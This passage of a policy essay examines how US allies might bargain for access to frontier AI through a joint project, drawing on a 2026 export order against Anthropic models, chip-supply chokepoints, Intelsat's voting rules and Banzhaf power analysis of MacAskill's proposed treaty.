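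The administration also had a long-running quarrel with Anthropic. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using the company's models because it would not let the Pentagon use them for every lawful purpose. In March the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk". Some observers therefore saw the June order as further punishment, according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026). Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the administration, said he couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme hawkishness about national security.

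On 22 June OpenAI released an update to GPT-5.5-Cyber, which scored 85.6% on a test of reproducing known software vulnerabilities, against 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) found it unclear why that release could go ahead while Anthropic's models stayed under export controls. The difference in treatment suggests that the quarrel mattered. But in the same week OpenAI limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of approved customers at the government's request, so officials were probably also worried about the technology itself.

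Later events fit Leicht's explanation less well. Once London had asked for an exemption, American officials knew what the order was doing to an ally and kept it in place. They restored Mythos to American organisations first. Their request in September specifically concerned a foreign government's testers, so they could hardly have overlooked the effect on Britain. Still, a government using AI as a weapon normally attaches a demand, and none is known in this case either. The American official described a more ordinary rule, under which the United States goes first and its partners wait until its review is finished.

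Allies therefore have good reason to fear delay and sudden interruption. They have less evidence so far that Washington will use access to extract concessions, but after the June order every government can see how easily it could. Another such order would also harm the United States. Brookings' *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* (2026) argues that the June order damaged the American plan to export AI and strengthened foreign demands for sovereign AI.

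Britain's experience raises doubts about Snyder's theory, or at least about the usual remedy for a state that fears abandonment, which is to draw closer to its ally. Britain was already about as close as a government could get, but in June it got the models back no sooner than anyone else.

### The same order against a contract, a treaty and a copy

Whether membership of a joint project would have helped depends on what a member would hold, and the June order is a useful test of the options.

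A contract would have given a customer little protection. It binds Anthropic, not the Commerce Department, and commercial contracts usually excuse a supplier that stops because the law requires it. The customer might get a refund. It might also ask an American court to strike down the order, and it would have a respectable argument. Export rules cover the "release" of technology, and the Harvard Law Review essay doubts that a user who sends a question and reads the answer has received any. The user never sees the model's weights or source code, and the department has long treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The government could reply that a rival can train its own model on enough of these answers, a technique called distillation. Few courts could settle such a question in time to help. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, when only a week of the cut-off remained.

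If the allies had held a treaty right of access, the June order would have put Washington in breach of it and given them lawful grounds to retaliate, unless the treaty's exceptions allowed the order. Many trade agreements let each party take whatever steps it considers necessary for its essential security. The June order invoked national security, so a treaty with a clause like that would have changed almost nothing.

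Even a treaty without such a clause might not restrain the department, because some treaties bind the United States internationally but cannot be enforced in American courts until Congress passes a law to carry them out. Allies would therefore want a statute that exempts members from this kind of order. A law of December 2023 is a partial precedent. Under it, the State Department exempted Britain and Australia from licences for many defence exports once it was satisfied that their export controls were comparable to American ones. The exchange resembles the one Snyder described, since the two governments gained more reliable access by tying their policy more closely to Washington's.

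A treaty could also delay a cut-off. A 30-day notice period would have lasted longer than the whole shutdown. Washington would be unlikely to wait that long if it believed a model was dangerous, but it might agree to show allied experts its evidence within a day or two. Sharing the evidence could have made a real difference in June. The German Marshall Fund reports that every model Anthropic tested could produce the exploit that had led to the shutdown. The British institute already knew Fable's safeguards well and could perhaps have established this in the first week.

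A copy of the weights on an ally's own computers would have been the best protection, since a letter to a company in San Francisco could not switch those computers off. But Washington would decide whether the ally got the copy. According to the essay, access to the weights is probably a release of technology, so sending them abroad would need American permission from the start. Fable was only three days old on 12 June, and an ally that did not yet have its weights would have had only older models, which Anthropic was still selling anyway. Local weights would help against a much broader order than the one in June, but they would have been no use in September, when the British institute was waiting for a model it had never received.

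This is also the protection Washington would be most reluctant to grant. Officials who feared a jailbreak would worry far more about weights held abroad, because anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to ignore its safeguards. Splitting the weights among the members, as MacAskill proposes, would reduce this risk, but then no ally could run the model alone.

Membership might also protect the allies through the project's staff. The June order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the company's two best models. If engineers from Britain, Canada, Japan and Germany worked throughout a joint project, an order based on nationality would lock out many of the people who ran it. Washington could exempt them by name, or keep the most important jobs for Americans. Unless it took such precautions, it would have trouble cutting off the allies without also stopping its own training run.

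## What could the allies withhold, or build without the United States?

Allies would have to negotiate for any of these protections, and the terms would depend on what each side could do if the talks failed. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule under which each side gets what it would have without an agreement, called its outside option. In the simplest version, the two sides then split the remaining gain equally.

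Suppose, with invented numbers, that a joint project is worth 100. Without it, the United States would have its own AI, worth 70, and the allies would continue as customers, which is worth 5 to them. The project therefore creates a gain of 25. If the two sides split that gain equally, the United States ends up with 82.5 and the allies with 17.5. If the allies' alternative to the project were worth 15 instead of 5, the gain would fall to 15 and the split would be 77.5 to 22.5. The allies would get 5 more without ever using that alternative.

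Write *T* for the value of the project, *u* for the American outside option and *a* for the allied one. The allies receive

(*T* − *u* + *a*) / 2.

They can therefore improve their terms by lowering *u* as well as by raising *a*. If they could withhold something that cut the American option from 70 to 60, the split would again be 77.5 to 22.5. But an embargo also hurts the country that imposes it. If it lowered both outside options by 10, to 60 and −5, the split would go back to 82.5 to 17.5. Withholding helps the allies only if it would hurt the United States more than it hurt them.

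The calculation assumes both sides know each other's options, bargain equally well and feel the same way about risk. It treats the allies as one party and control over AI as something the two sides can divide like money. It also assumes there is a gain to share. If American officials thought their own programme was worth 96, the two outside options would add up to more than 100 and there would be no deal.

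Economists disagree about how much an outside option is worth in a negotiation. In *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (1986), Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky studied two equally patient sides that earn nothing while they talk. The sides split the prize evenly unless one could get more than half by leaving, in which case it gets exactly what leaving would bring. If the United States could get 70 out of 100 on its own, it would get 70 and the allies 30, whether the allies' own option was worth 5 or 15. Nash's rule, under which a better option would raise the allies' share, probably fits AI better, because American laboratories would keep training models during the talks. But the 1986 model suggests that a weak allied project might gain its members nothing.

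### What each ally supplies

TSMC, SK Hynix and Samsung all rely on ASML's most advanced machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light (EUV). ASML won its monopoly on these machines after a 30-year race, according to CSET's *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*.

Memory has become scarcer as data centers multiply. A model's weights sit in high-bandwidth memory while the model runs, and the speed at which data moves between memory and processor limits how many requests the model can serve. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* reports a forecast that data centers would account for 70% of demand for memory chips in 2026. Memory prices rose by about 90% in the first quarter of that year. American factories make little memory, though Micron, an American company, is one of the three large makers of high-bandwidth memory.

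Japan is strongest in the materials that chip factories use up and the equipment that supports their main machines. Japanese companies make nearly all the light-sensitive coatings, called photoresists, for EUV printing. Ajinomoto, also Japanese, supplies almost all of the insulating film on which chipmakers mount advanced processors.

The table shows the approximate size of each position and how soon American AI developers would probably notice a complete stop. The times are rough estimates.

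| Supply | Allied share | Time until a shortage |
|---|---|---|
| New EUV machines (Netherlands) | All | A year or more |
| Advanced processors (Taiwan) | Over 90% | Weeks |
| High-bandwidth memory (South Korea) | About four-fifths in 2025 | One to a few months |
| EUV photoresists (Japan) | About nine-tenths | A few months |
| Silicon wafers (Japan) | About half | Several months |

Each of these positions depends partly on American technology. ASML bought the San Diego company Cymer in 2013 and still develops light sources there. In ASML's *San Diego at a glance*, one of its engineers calls the site the only place on Earth where the company creates some of its most advanced light-source technology. *The Fab visualizations*, an unsigned online book, puts the American share of ASML's spending on suppliers at about 13%. That share matters less than whether ASML could replace the American parts,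 and it could not replace the light source quickly. TSMC and the Korean memory makers also depend on American machines for depositing, etching and inspecting layers of material, and most chip designers use American software.

These parts also give Washington legal leverage. Under the Foreign Direct Product Rule, the Commerce Department can require a licence for goods made abroad if they contain or result from certain American technology. Tech Policy Press' *Why ASML’s Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn’t Give Europe Strategic Control* argues that it would therefore be much harder for the Netherlands to replace American markets, components and regulatory goodwill than for the United States to manage without Dutch consent.

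### Hours against months

The June order gave Anthropic 90 minutes to shut off two models. No ally could stop American AI that fast, because the chips already in American data centers would keep running whatever ASML, TSMC or SK Hynix did. An embargo would affect only chips not yet delivered. After one year, a laboratory that had planned to double its stock of chips every year would have half as many as planned, and after two years, a quarter.

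A ban on new EUV machines would work even more slowly. ASML has made 340 and retired 26, according to The Economist's *Has China obtained the world’s most important machine*, so about 314 remain in use. ASML (2026) expected to be able to make around 65 standard EUV machines in 2026 and planned to raise that by 30%, to roughly 85, in 2027. If it delivered none in 2027, chip makers worldwide would have about a fifth fewer machines than they expected. The shortfall would take months to affect chip output, because a new machine takes months to install and a wafer spends about three months in an advanced factory.

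ASML could act faster by withdrawing its engineers. The Economist reports that the company monitors its EUV machines online and that its own staff handle the components it ships to customers' factories. Servicing and upgrades brought in about 30% of its sales in the second quarter of 2026. Without spare parts, machines would start to fail within weeks or months. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could disable its machines in Taiwan remotely if China invaded. But shutting down those machines would close an ally's factories, and American data centers would still have the chips they already bought.

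Some chip embargoes do take effect quickly. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips, and China responded by blocking the company's exports from its Chinese factories. Honda had to stop production in Mexico before the end of October. A car factory needs new chips for every car it builds, so it runs out in weeks, whereas a data center can keep using the same processors for years.

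The law would slow an embargo further. According to CSIS, the Dutch and Japanese governments cannot impose their own controls on goods not already covered by the Wassenaar Arrangement, a multilateral agreement on exports with military uses. The limit may be looser, because in 2023 the Netherlands put some older ASML machines on a national control list. The EU's obvious tool is the Anti-Coercion Instrument, a 2023 law that allows export restrictions against a country that uses economic pressure on a member state. The European Commission may take four months to examine a case, and member states usually have eight to ten weeks to vote on its finding, whereas Anthropic's models came back in 18 days.

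An ally could therefore lose access and give in before its own embargo had any effect, while Washington would have months to retaliate or find substitutes. The allies' one advantage is that the damage from their embargo would be harder to undo. Washington can restore access to a model within a day, but a factory that missed a year of new machines could not make up the lost production so easily. That might worry an American government planning several years ahead, but perhaps not one facing an election in November.

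### What an embargo would cost its sender

Refusing to deliver machines to factories in the United States would cost ASML little. The United States accounted for about 16% of its revenue in 2025, according to CSIS. The same share of the 43 to 45 billion euros ASML forecast for 2026 would be about 7 billion euros. ASML could probably sell the machines elsewhere, since Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up* (2026) reports that its planned supply will not fully meet demand in 2027 or 2028.

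But this embargo would barely affect American AI, because most of the processors come from Taiwan. IEP Bocconi's *Why ASML is the EU’s most Important Bargaining Chip* describes TSMC and ASML as closely connected chokepoints. The Netherlands would have to cut off TSMC to reduce Nvidia's supply of processors, and the two Korean companies to reduce its supply of memory. Taiwan and South Korea would suffer first, and ASML would lose most of the business that now makes it profitable. It earned 5 billion euros on sales of 11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Quell 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*).

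The Netherlands might try a narrower rule that let TSMC keep its machines if it stopped making chips for American customers. TSMC could not accept that, since American companies buy most of its output. The Taiwanese government could not accept it either, for the same security reasons that make its own embargo unlikely.

South Korea could withhold high-bandwidth memory, which would take effect sooner than anything else an ally could do without involving a third country. If SK Hynix and Samsung stopped deliveries, Nvidia would run short within months, and Micron could not fill the gap. But high-bandwidth memory has few other buyers, so the Korean companies would lose their best customers at the height of a boom. Seoul would also have to override long-term contracts that guarantee priority to large cloud companies. American officials could respond with tariffs or by questioning the US troop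 presence in Korea, and Micron would have a strong incentive to expand.

Japan has tried something similar against South Korea. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, it began requiring individual licences for exports of three chip-making materials, including photoresists and hydrogen fluoride. Samsung and SK Hynix kept their factories running. Korean companies bought from elsewhere and developed their own supplies, and Japanese makers of hydrogen fluoride lost much of their Korean business. Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023 after relations improved. The measure was milder than an embargo, but it still gave South Korea a lasting reason to buy less from Japan.

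Brookings advises middle powers against using their supply positions to apply pressure, because this would invite the confrontation they want to avoid. It prefers to treat mutual dependence as a reason for restraint on both sides. That is sensible in ordinary times, but a government's supply position can deter Washington only if Washington thinks the government might use it.

### Leicht's half-trillion-dollar laboratory

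The allies could also try to improve their alternative to a joint project with the United States. Leicht's June essay *The Moonshot*, which also called the allies collateral damage, sets out the most detailed plan. He assumes that the best AI will bring a decisive advantage and that no ally can rely on the United States for access to it. He argues that a government that believes both needs its own frontier model, and that anything smaller is "sovereignty theatre".

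He would start with the EU, Canada and Australia, because he doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join a project that Washington opposed. They could join later at a higher price. The laboratory would be structured like a private company, with about seven founders chosen for their research judgment and offices in several cities. It would absorb teams from companies such as Mistral and Cohere. Each government would appoint a senior politician, a "project czar", to deal with the laboratory and keep ministries from interfering in technical work. The states would own the company, as European governments once owned much of Airbus, and they could not withdraw their equity early.

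Leicht estimates the cost at roughly $500 billion over four years. His items add up to between 486 and 511 billion:

| Item | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centers | 275–300 |
| Rented computers and public supercomputers for the start | 25 |
| Buying up existing AI companies | 25 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Electricity and grid improvements | 13 |
| Access to foreign coding agents for 18 months | 3 |
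| Payments to voters, regions and industries to keep their support | 80 |

The largest item would buy about 3 million chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which would need 5 to 6 gigawatts of power. That is five times the 600,000-chip minimum that the EU's tender sets for all seven gigafactories combined. Running at 40% of peak speed, all of them together could reach the training limit in MacAskill's treaty in about four days. Leicht's plan needs so many because the laboratory would also use them for thousands of experiments, for further training after the main run and for the AI agents that write much of a modern laboratory's code.

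Several of the figures are guesses. For example, he budgets $10 billion for 150 senior researchers, but at the salaries he gives, $5 million to $8 million a year, they would earn less than $5 billion in total over four years. He says his chip and data-center figures could be off by a lot, though he is fairly confident of the order of magnitude. A price of about $100,000 per installed chip does not look too low, since he allows for the coalition's inexperience and for competition with American buyers.

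If everything went well, the laboratory might have a rudimentary model, a few months behind the frontier, within months of opening its first large data center. It might have a frontier model about two years after the laboratory's launch. Until then it would depend on American chips, and probably on American coding agents too. The proposal therefore includes a "coercion shield". If Washington stopped selling chips to the project, the coalition would stop supplying EUV machines, raw materials and, if East Asian countries had joined, memory. The coalition would be asking little of the Americans, who would only have to keep selling. Nvidia would have a strong interest in persuading them to do so, since it would otherwise lose a customer and its suppliers.

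### The Oxford blueprint

Half a year before the June order, 29 researchers, including the Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, published a cheaper idea through Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) addresses "AI bridge powers", countries with good researchers, data and some compute, but too little of each to stay at the frontier alone.

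Their case for pooling depends on the difference between training a model and running it. Training costs the same however many people later use the model, but running it, which is called inference, costs more as use grows. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI*, a shorter version of the argument, compares training to writing a book and inference to printing copies. Ten countries could pay for training together, and each could then run the model at home under its own laws.

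They would pool researchers and data as well as compute. Of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning, 87 either came from a country other than the United States and China or worked in one in late 2025. That figure overstates the strength of the bridge powers, because it includes people who have spent their careers in California and because citations do not show that someone can run a training cluster. Governments could share the high cost of having experts label and check training data. The project would have a few central sites, members would contribute in kind, and its leaders could act without asking every member.

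Abecassis and colleagues favor selective bets over matching American spending. They would fund work that they think depends less on scale, such as reliability and better reasoning. Banks, hospitals and ministries need software they can trust, and American laboratories might neglect that market. They cite DeepSeek and Mistral as companies that came fairly close to the frontier with less money. If the partnership fell short, its members would still have trained specialists, built data centers and strengthened their negotiating position.

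Leicht disagrees most sharply with that last point. He argues that if American models remain on sale, allies would do better to buy them than to pay for a laboratory that is always some months behind. If Washington withholds its best models, he adds, the laboratory won't be able to see them to copy them, and it will fall further behind. His argument seems too strong. During an interruption like the one in June, a hospital would much rather have last year's model than none, and a working laboratory would be easier to expand than one that existed only on paper. But such a laboratory would add only a little to *a* in the bargaining formula.

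The blueprint's cost estimates are also much lower than Leicht's. It projects that in 2028 a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and a leading cluster $20.6 billion. These figures extend past growth rates from a 2025 baseline, and the blueprint notes that they cover one run and one cluster, not a laboratory's annual budget. Actual spending has already exceeded its 2026 projection of $5.7 billion for a cluster. By Leicht's account, Anthropic was paying xAI $1.25 billion a month in 2026, or $15 billion a year, to rent one cluster.

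### American chips, allied money and time

Both plans depend on Nvidia. According to the blueprint's footnotes, access to enough computing power means, in practice, chips produced by American companies, and reducing this dependence would take a parallel investment in semiconductors. American officials could easily stop sales of these chips, because they already have the legal authority and almost all the chips come from a few American firms. They have allowed sales of advanced chips to China partly to discourage it from developing its own. They would have less reason to worry about this with Europe, which is further from developing its own chips.

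Designing an allied chip would not solve the problem soon. TSMC could make it, but with American machines, so American export rules could still apply. Brookings suggests joint purchases, chip reserves and support for manufacturers such as Japan's Rapidus, but admits that none of this would close the gap at the frontier. Buying early would help because chips already installed in Norway or Quebec would keep working after an American embargo began. The embargo would therefore take time to have an effect, which would weaken it just as delay would weaken an allied one. The coalition would do best to fill its first data centers before Washington took the project seriously, but this would be hard to arrange because several parliaments would have to approve the plan.

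In principle, the allies have the money. Spending $125 billion a year would take roughly half a percent of the combined output of the EU, Canada and Australia, and in 2025 Germany alone created a 500-billion-euro infrastructure fund to spend over twelve years. But Brookings estimates that even a narrower effort, on AI for factories and robots, would need several hundred billion dollars, while existing European and national programmes can plausibly provide tens of billions. All EU member states must agree to the bloc's long-term budget, their parliaments must ratify new sources of revenue, and the EU starts repaying its pandemic borrowing in 2028. MacAskill would ask the founders other than the United States for $150 billion. Leicht's plan would cost its members more than three times that, and they would bear all the risk of failure.

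Time is an even tighter limit. Abecassis and colleagues counted on five gigafactories in 2027, but the first is now unlikely to open before the second half of 2028. A laboratory that launched in 2027 would reach the frontier in 2029 on Leicht's optimistic schedule. It would have to catch up with competitors that were using their own AI agents to speed up their research, and it might not be allowed to buy their best tools.

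An unfinished project adds to the allies' outside option only in proportion to its chance of success. In the invented units of the earlier example, a one-in-four chance of raising the option from 5 to 45 would make it worth 15 today, before costs. If the attempt cost 10, the option would be worth 5 again, and the allies would have gained no bargaining power.

### Which threats would the allies carry out?

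A threat is credible if the government making it would still want to carry it out even after the threat had failed to persuade. An outright embargo on the United States fails this test. In *Europa moet trachten wederkerigheid af te dwingen bij de VS*, the Dutch commentator Boekestijn (2026) proposes to deny the United States ASML's machines unless Europe gets access to advanced American models, and to start talking to China if that doesn't work. If Washington refused, the Dutch government would have to choose between a trade war with its main protector and an embarrassing retreat, and Washington would expect it to retreat.

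A refusal to give up sales to China would be far more credible, because those sales earn the allies money. The United States wants its allies to tighten their controls on chip-making equipment, and Quell reports that the Dutch equipment maker ASML expects about a fifth of its 2026 sales, or around 9 billion euros, to come from China. Tech Policy Press reports that the economists Niclas Poitiers and Tillman Schenk see this as European leverage. The article argues that the leverage belongs to the Netherlands, since each EU country controls its own exports, and that the United States prefers to deal with one government at a time.

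Congress is now trying to remove that leverage. The MATCH Act would make allies adopt American rules on chip-making equipment or face American restrictions, and would forbid ASML to service machines it has already sold to Chinese customers. Its supporters want to attach it to the annual defence bill in December 2026. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the Dutch trade minister, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". If the MATCH Act passes, his government will ask Washington not to enforce it and will consider countermeasures with the EU, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (Ma (2026), in *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*). He has not publicly threatened to withhold machines from American factories.

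Even so, Reiners (2026) points out in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* that the White House could decide how strictly to apply the law. Dutch negotiators might then offer to accept some of the restrictions in exchange for a place in a joint project. They would want a lot in return, because China could retaliate by withholding rare earths.

The current shortages give allies another source of pressure. ASML and the memory makers can't supply everyone, so some customers have to wait. Allied governments could encourage these companies to serve the joint project first, but only if it gave allies real rights. They could also speed up or delay the permits, power connections and subsidies that new factories need. ASML is considering another 30% increase in its EUV capacity for 2028. MacAskill hopes that allies will deliver this kind of extra supply, and allies could hold it back without breaking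 a contract or announcing an embargo.

Leicht's coercion shield falls between these measures and an outright embargo. The allies would use it in response to an American cut-off, so they would already have lost the chip supply they were trying to protect, and Washington could end the dispute by resuming sales. The threat would be more convincing if the members had passed the necessary laws and agreed in advance what would trigger them. But carrying it out would still damage Taiwan and South Korea if ASML stopped supplying their factories, and it would hurt the allies' own data centers, which use the same chips.

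The threat to build a rival to the American laboratories is weaker. Leicht himself expects that "in the real world, none of this will happen". Governments have committed money to national programmes and to the European Future AI Initiative, which could give them a usable fallback model within a few years. But no government has set aside anything close to his $500 billion, and American negotiators can see that from the budgets.

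## How much control would a share of the votes buy?

If the allies won a place in a joint project, the United States would probably offer them shares with voting rights. But an owner's share of the votes can differ from its share of the control. Suppose a company's three owners hold 49%, 49% and 2% of the votes. Any two of them can outvote the third, so the smallest owner has as much power as each of the others. If they held 52%, 46% and 2%, the largest owner would decide everything.

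In 1965 the American lawyer John Banzhaf used the board of Nassau County, near New York City, to show how misleading vote totals can be. Its six supervisors had 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes, and a motion needed 58 of the 115. Any two of the three largest members could pass a motion, and no motion could pass without two of them, so the supervisor with 21 votes, almost a fifth of the total, could never change a result.

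The Banzhaf index measures a member's power by counting the combinations of members that have enough votes to pass a motion but wouldn't without that member. The member's index is this count divided by the total of all members' counts. In the company with 49%, 49% and 2%, any two owners can pass a motion. Both owners in a pair are essential to it, but nobody is essential when all three agree. Each owner belongs to two pairs, so each has a count of two out of a total of six, or a third of the power.

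The index treats all combinations as equally likely, although some governments are more likely to vote together than others. It describes what the rules make possible, but it is a poor forecast of how governments will vote at any particular meeting. It is still useful for judging a founding treaty, because the rules will probably outlast the governments that sign it.

### Intelsat's rules of 1964

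MacAskill took his voting system from Intelsat, whose members had votes in proportion to their share of the costs. The annex to the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) gives the United States 61.0%, held by COMSAT. Britain had 8.4%, France and West Germany 6.1% each, Canada 3.75%, Australia 2.75% and Japan 2.0%. Other European states held the rest. When new members joined, the existing members' shares shrank in proportion, but the newcomers could never hold more than 17% in total. The American share could therefore fall no lower than 83% of 61%, or 50.6%. Forethought's Intelsat study gives 60.1% and 50.5% instead, but a starting share of 60.1% could have fallen to just below half.

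The negotiators based the shares on forecasts of international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, according to Forethought, so calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico gave the United States extra votes. The founders of an AI project would have a similar argument over what to count. Counting installed chips would favour the United States, while counting chip-making capacity would favour South Korea and the Netherlands.

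In 1964 the United States held 61 of the 100 points, enough to win any ordinary vote alone. But the treaty listed fourteen kinds of decision that needed the largest member's votes plus 12.5 points, or 73.5 in total. These included the type of satellite, budgets, large contracts, launches, charges and the terms for new members. Washington had insisted on bringing Canada, Japan and Australia into the negotiations as a counterweight to the Europeans, who bargained as a bloc. Those three countries together held 8.5 points, so even with their support the United States needed 4 more from Europe.

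Europe had 30.5 points and could block a listed decision if nearly all its members voted against it. Britain, France and West Germany couldn't block one by themselves, because the United States could still get the 12.5 points it needed from the other members, which held 18.4.

After 60 days without agreement, the margin dropped to 8.5 points for the choice of satellite for global coverage, and for budgets, contracts and launches for the first satellites. Canada, Japan and Australia together could then supply exactly the 8.5 points the United States needed, so Europe could delay these decisions by two months but could not block them for good.

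The table gives the Banzhaf index if Europe votes as one bloc and Canada, Japan and Australia as another.

| Decision | Points needed | United States (61) | Europe (30.5) | Canada, Japan and Australia (8.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | More than 50 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Listed | 73.5 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| First satellites, after 60 days | 69.5 | 60% | 20% | 20% |

During the first 60 days, Europe and the United States each needed the other's votes to pass a listed decision, so each had half the power. After that, where the lower margin applied, Europe had no more power than three countries with less than a third of its votes.

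Europe's power to block the other listed decisions was also insecure, because every new member gave the United States another possible partner. Once new members held about 4.4% of the votes, they could join Canada, Japan and Australia to supply all 12.5 points the United States needed, without any European support. A bloc with just enough votes to stop a decision when it signs may lose that power as more members join.

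Other rules in the treaty also favoured large members. A country needed a 1.5% share for its own seat on the governing committee, so the Netherlands, with 1.0%, had to share a seat. A meeting was valid only if the members present together held at least 8.5 percentage points more of the vote than the largest member. This meant that the United States, but not Europe, could stop a meeting by staying away.

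The treaty required members to seek unanimity first, and Forethought reports that they made most decisions unanimously. The voting rules probably still affected what they agreed on, because a member that knows it would lose a vote has good reason to accept a compromise.

### Why Washington gave up its majority

These rules were interim. The treaty required the committee to report on permanent arrangements by January 1969, and everyone expected the allies to do better in the second agreement. According to Forethought, American negotiators had accepted this in exchange for control in the early years. They cared most about the first big decisions, especially the choice of a satellite that would serve developing countries as well as Europe, and they could make those decisions while they held a majority.

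The second round of talks lasted 27 months, and the new treaty took effect in 1973. Under the text published by the Government of Malta, no member of the board could cast more than 40% of the votes, and the other governors shared any excess equally. A substantive decision needed the support of either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all but three governors, whatever their votes. The United States could no longer pass anything alone, and to block a decision it needed three other governors on the board of about twenty to refuse along with it.

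Washington could have held out for longer, since the interim treaty stayed in force until a permanent one replaced it. In Seavey's *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (1985), Washburn, who led the American delegation when the talks ended, explained why it did not. Intelsat had 69 members when the negotiations began, and they wanted an international organisation instead of an American one. COMSAT's managers also expected other countries' use of the satellites to grow faster than American use, so COMSAT's share would fall whatever they signed. The share did fall, and the Cato Institute's *Great satellite shootout* puts it at 23% in the mid-1980s, far below the cap.

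In return, COMSAT remained manager for another six years. Even so, Washburn thought COMSAT's chairman took the outcome as a personal defeat. The package that broke the deadlock in 1970 came from Japan and Australia, two of the countries Washington had brought in as a counterweight to Europe.

The United States also had power outside the treaty, through its control of launches. The *Memorandum for Mr. Leonard Marks* (1968), from the White House's Office of Telecommunications Management, pointed out that no country could set up a regional satellite system without someone to launch it, and recommended that the United States refuse to launch satellites that conflicted with Intelsat's aims. It was easier for the United States to give up votes while other countries still depended on its rockets.

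MacAskill's draft treaty for AI is also interim. Permanent arrangements would follow within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. Allies would have less reason to trust this promise than Intelsat's members had to trust theirs, because five years after AGI the United States might be so far ahead that it no longer needed partners. Forethought accepts that the United States may be less willing to trade away future influence if it expects its dominance to grow.

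A joint project might also have no rivals. Lipscy's *Renegotiating the World Order* compares institutions including Intelsat and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), and argues that they change more readily when they face more competition. Intelsat's members could use undersea cables and hoped to build satellites of their own. The near-monopoly that MacAskill wants would leave dissatisfied members with few alternatives, so the allies would be wise to get the rights they need in the first treaty.

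### What 52% would decide

MacAskill's plan for Forethought would give the United States 52% of the equity and the eight other founders a combined 15%. Later members, including companies without votes, would share 23%. The remaining 10% would go to all countries in good standing, half of it divided equally and half by population.

MacAskill explains these numbers in a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of the plan. He accepts that most of the world would have too little say, but he assumes that the project needs the United States and that the United States would not agree to less influence.

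Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States would make them alone. On the Banzhaf index, which measures how often a member's vote can change the outcome, it would have 100% of the power on these decisions and everyone else would have none, including the other founders who had paid their share.

Major decisions, such as releasing a model or its weights, would have to pass two tests. The first is winning two-thirds of the votes. If all 100 points carry votes, the United States and the other founders have 67 between them, a third of a point more than they need. If every other shareholder opposed a decision, it would need the support of all nine founders, even New Zealand.

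This protection disappears if companies buy the 23 points. Only 77 points would then carry votes, and the United States would hold 52 of them, or 67.5%, enough to pass the first test alone. The result also depends on whether the 10% for countries in good standing carries votes. The plan is unclear about this, because MacAskill ties votes to equity but lists influence over decisions as a benefit only for members.

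| Who holds the 23 points | Do the 10 points carry votes? | Total votes | US share | Extra points the US needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | Yes | 100 | 52.0% | 14.7 |
| Countries | No | 90 | 57.8% | 8 |
| Companies, or nobody yet | Yes | 77 | 67.5% | None |
| Companies, or nobody yet | No | 67 | 77.6% | None |

The United States has two-thirds of the votes by itself whenever 78 points or fewer carry votes. The project would sell the 23 points in stages, so it would start in one of the last two rows. Countries would have to buy just over 1 point to bring the United States below two-thirds if the 10 points carry votes, or more than 11 if they don't. MacAskill's list of major decisions doesn't include the order and timing of these sales, so the United States could vote to sell to companies first.

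Intelsat's old formula would avoid the problem. If a major decision needed the largest member's votes plus 12.5 percentage points, the United States would always need allied support, however many shares the companies held. If only the founders voted, it would need most of the other eight founders.

### Six founders out of nine

MacAskill's second test requires the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, regardless of how much equity each holds. The United States would need five of the other eight to agree, and any four of them could block a decision.

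The eight are the four other Five Eyes countries and four chip suppliers (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Either group could block a major decision if all four of its members voted against it, so an American proposal would need at least one supporter from each.

If companies hold the 23 points, the Banzhaf index gives the United States 25% of the power over major decisions and each ally about 9%, so the eight allies together have 75%. The United States then passes the first test alone, and a major decision needs the United States and at least five of the other eight founders. There are 93 combinations that pass (56 with five allies, 28 with six, 8 with seven and 1 with all eight). The United States is essential to all of them. Each ally is essential to the 35 in which exactly four of the other seven allies have joined. The nine founders are therefore essential 93 + 8 × 35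 = 373 times in total, and each founder's power is its share of that total.

That figure overstates the allies' control. The United States can stop a major decision alone, while an ally needs three others to join it. The index is also calculated as if each ally decided independently. But Washington could offer one of four objecting allies a tariff cut or threaten to reduce its access to intelligence, and if that ally gave in, the other three could not block the decision.

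American negotiators may object that the test gives small countries too much power. Four allies with equal shares would hold 7.5% of the equity and could stop a release that everyone else wanted. MacAskill answers that the United States would keep control of nearly everything else. If Washington ignored a vote, the founders would still have their kill switches and their parts of the encrypted weights.

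### Gaps in the draft treaty

The draft treaty in MacAskill's appendix omits the second test, the founders' consent, and requires only two-thirds of the votes for a major decision. This is probably an oversight, since he wrote the appendix to spell out his plan. But if governments signed the draft unchanged and companies held the 23 points, the United States could make every major decision alone. Those decisions include amending the treaty, so it could also remove the allies' remaining protections. To prevent this, the treaty itself would have to require the founders' consent and bar the United States from removing that requirement by amendment.

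The draft's list of major decisions covers which laboratory gets the contract, limits on the principles the AI follows, the deployment of models, the release of weights and the transfer of intellectual property. It also covers the exclusion of applicants, a country's good standing, amendments and enforcement.

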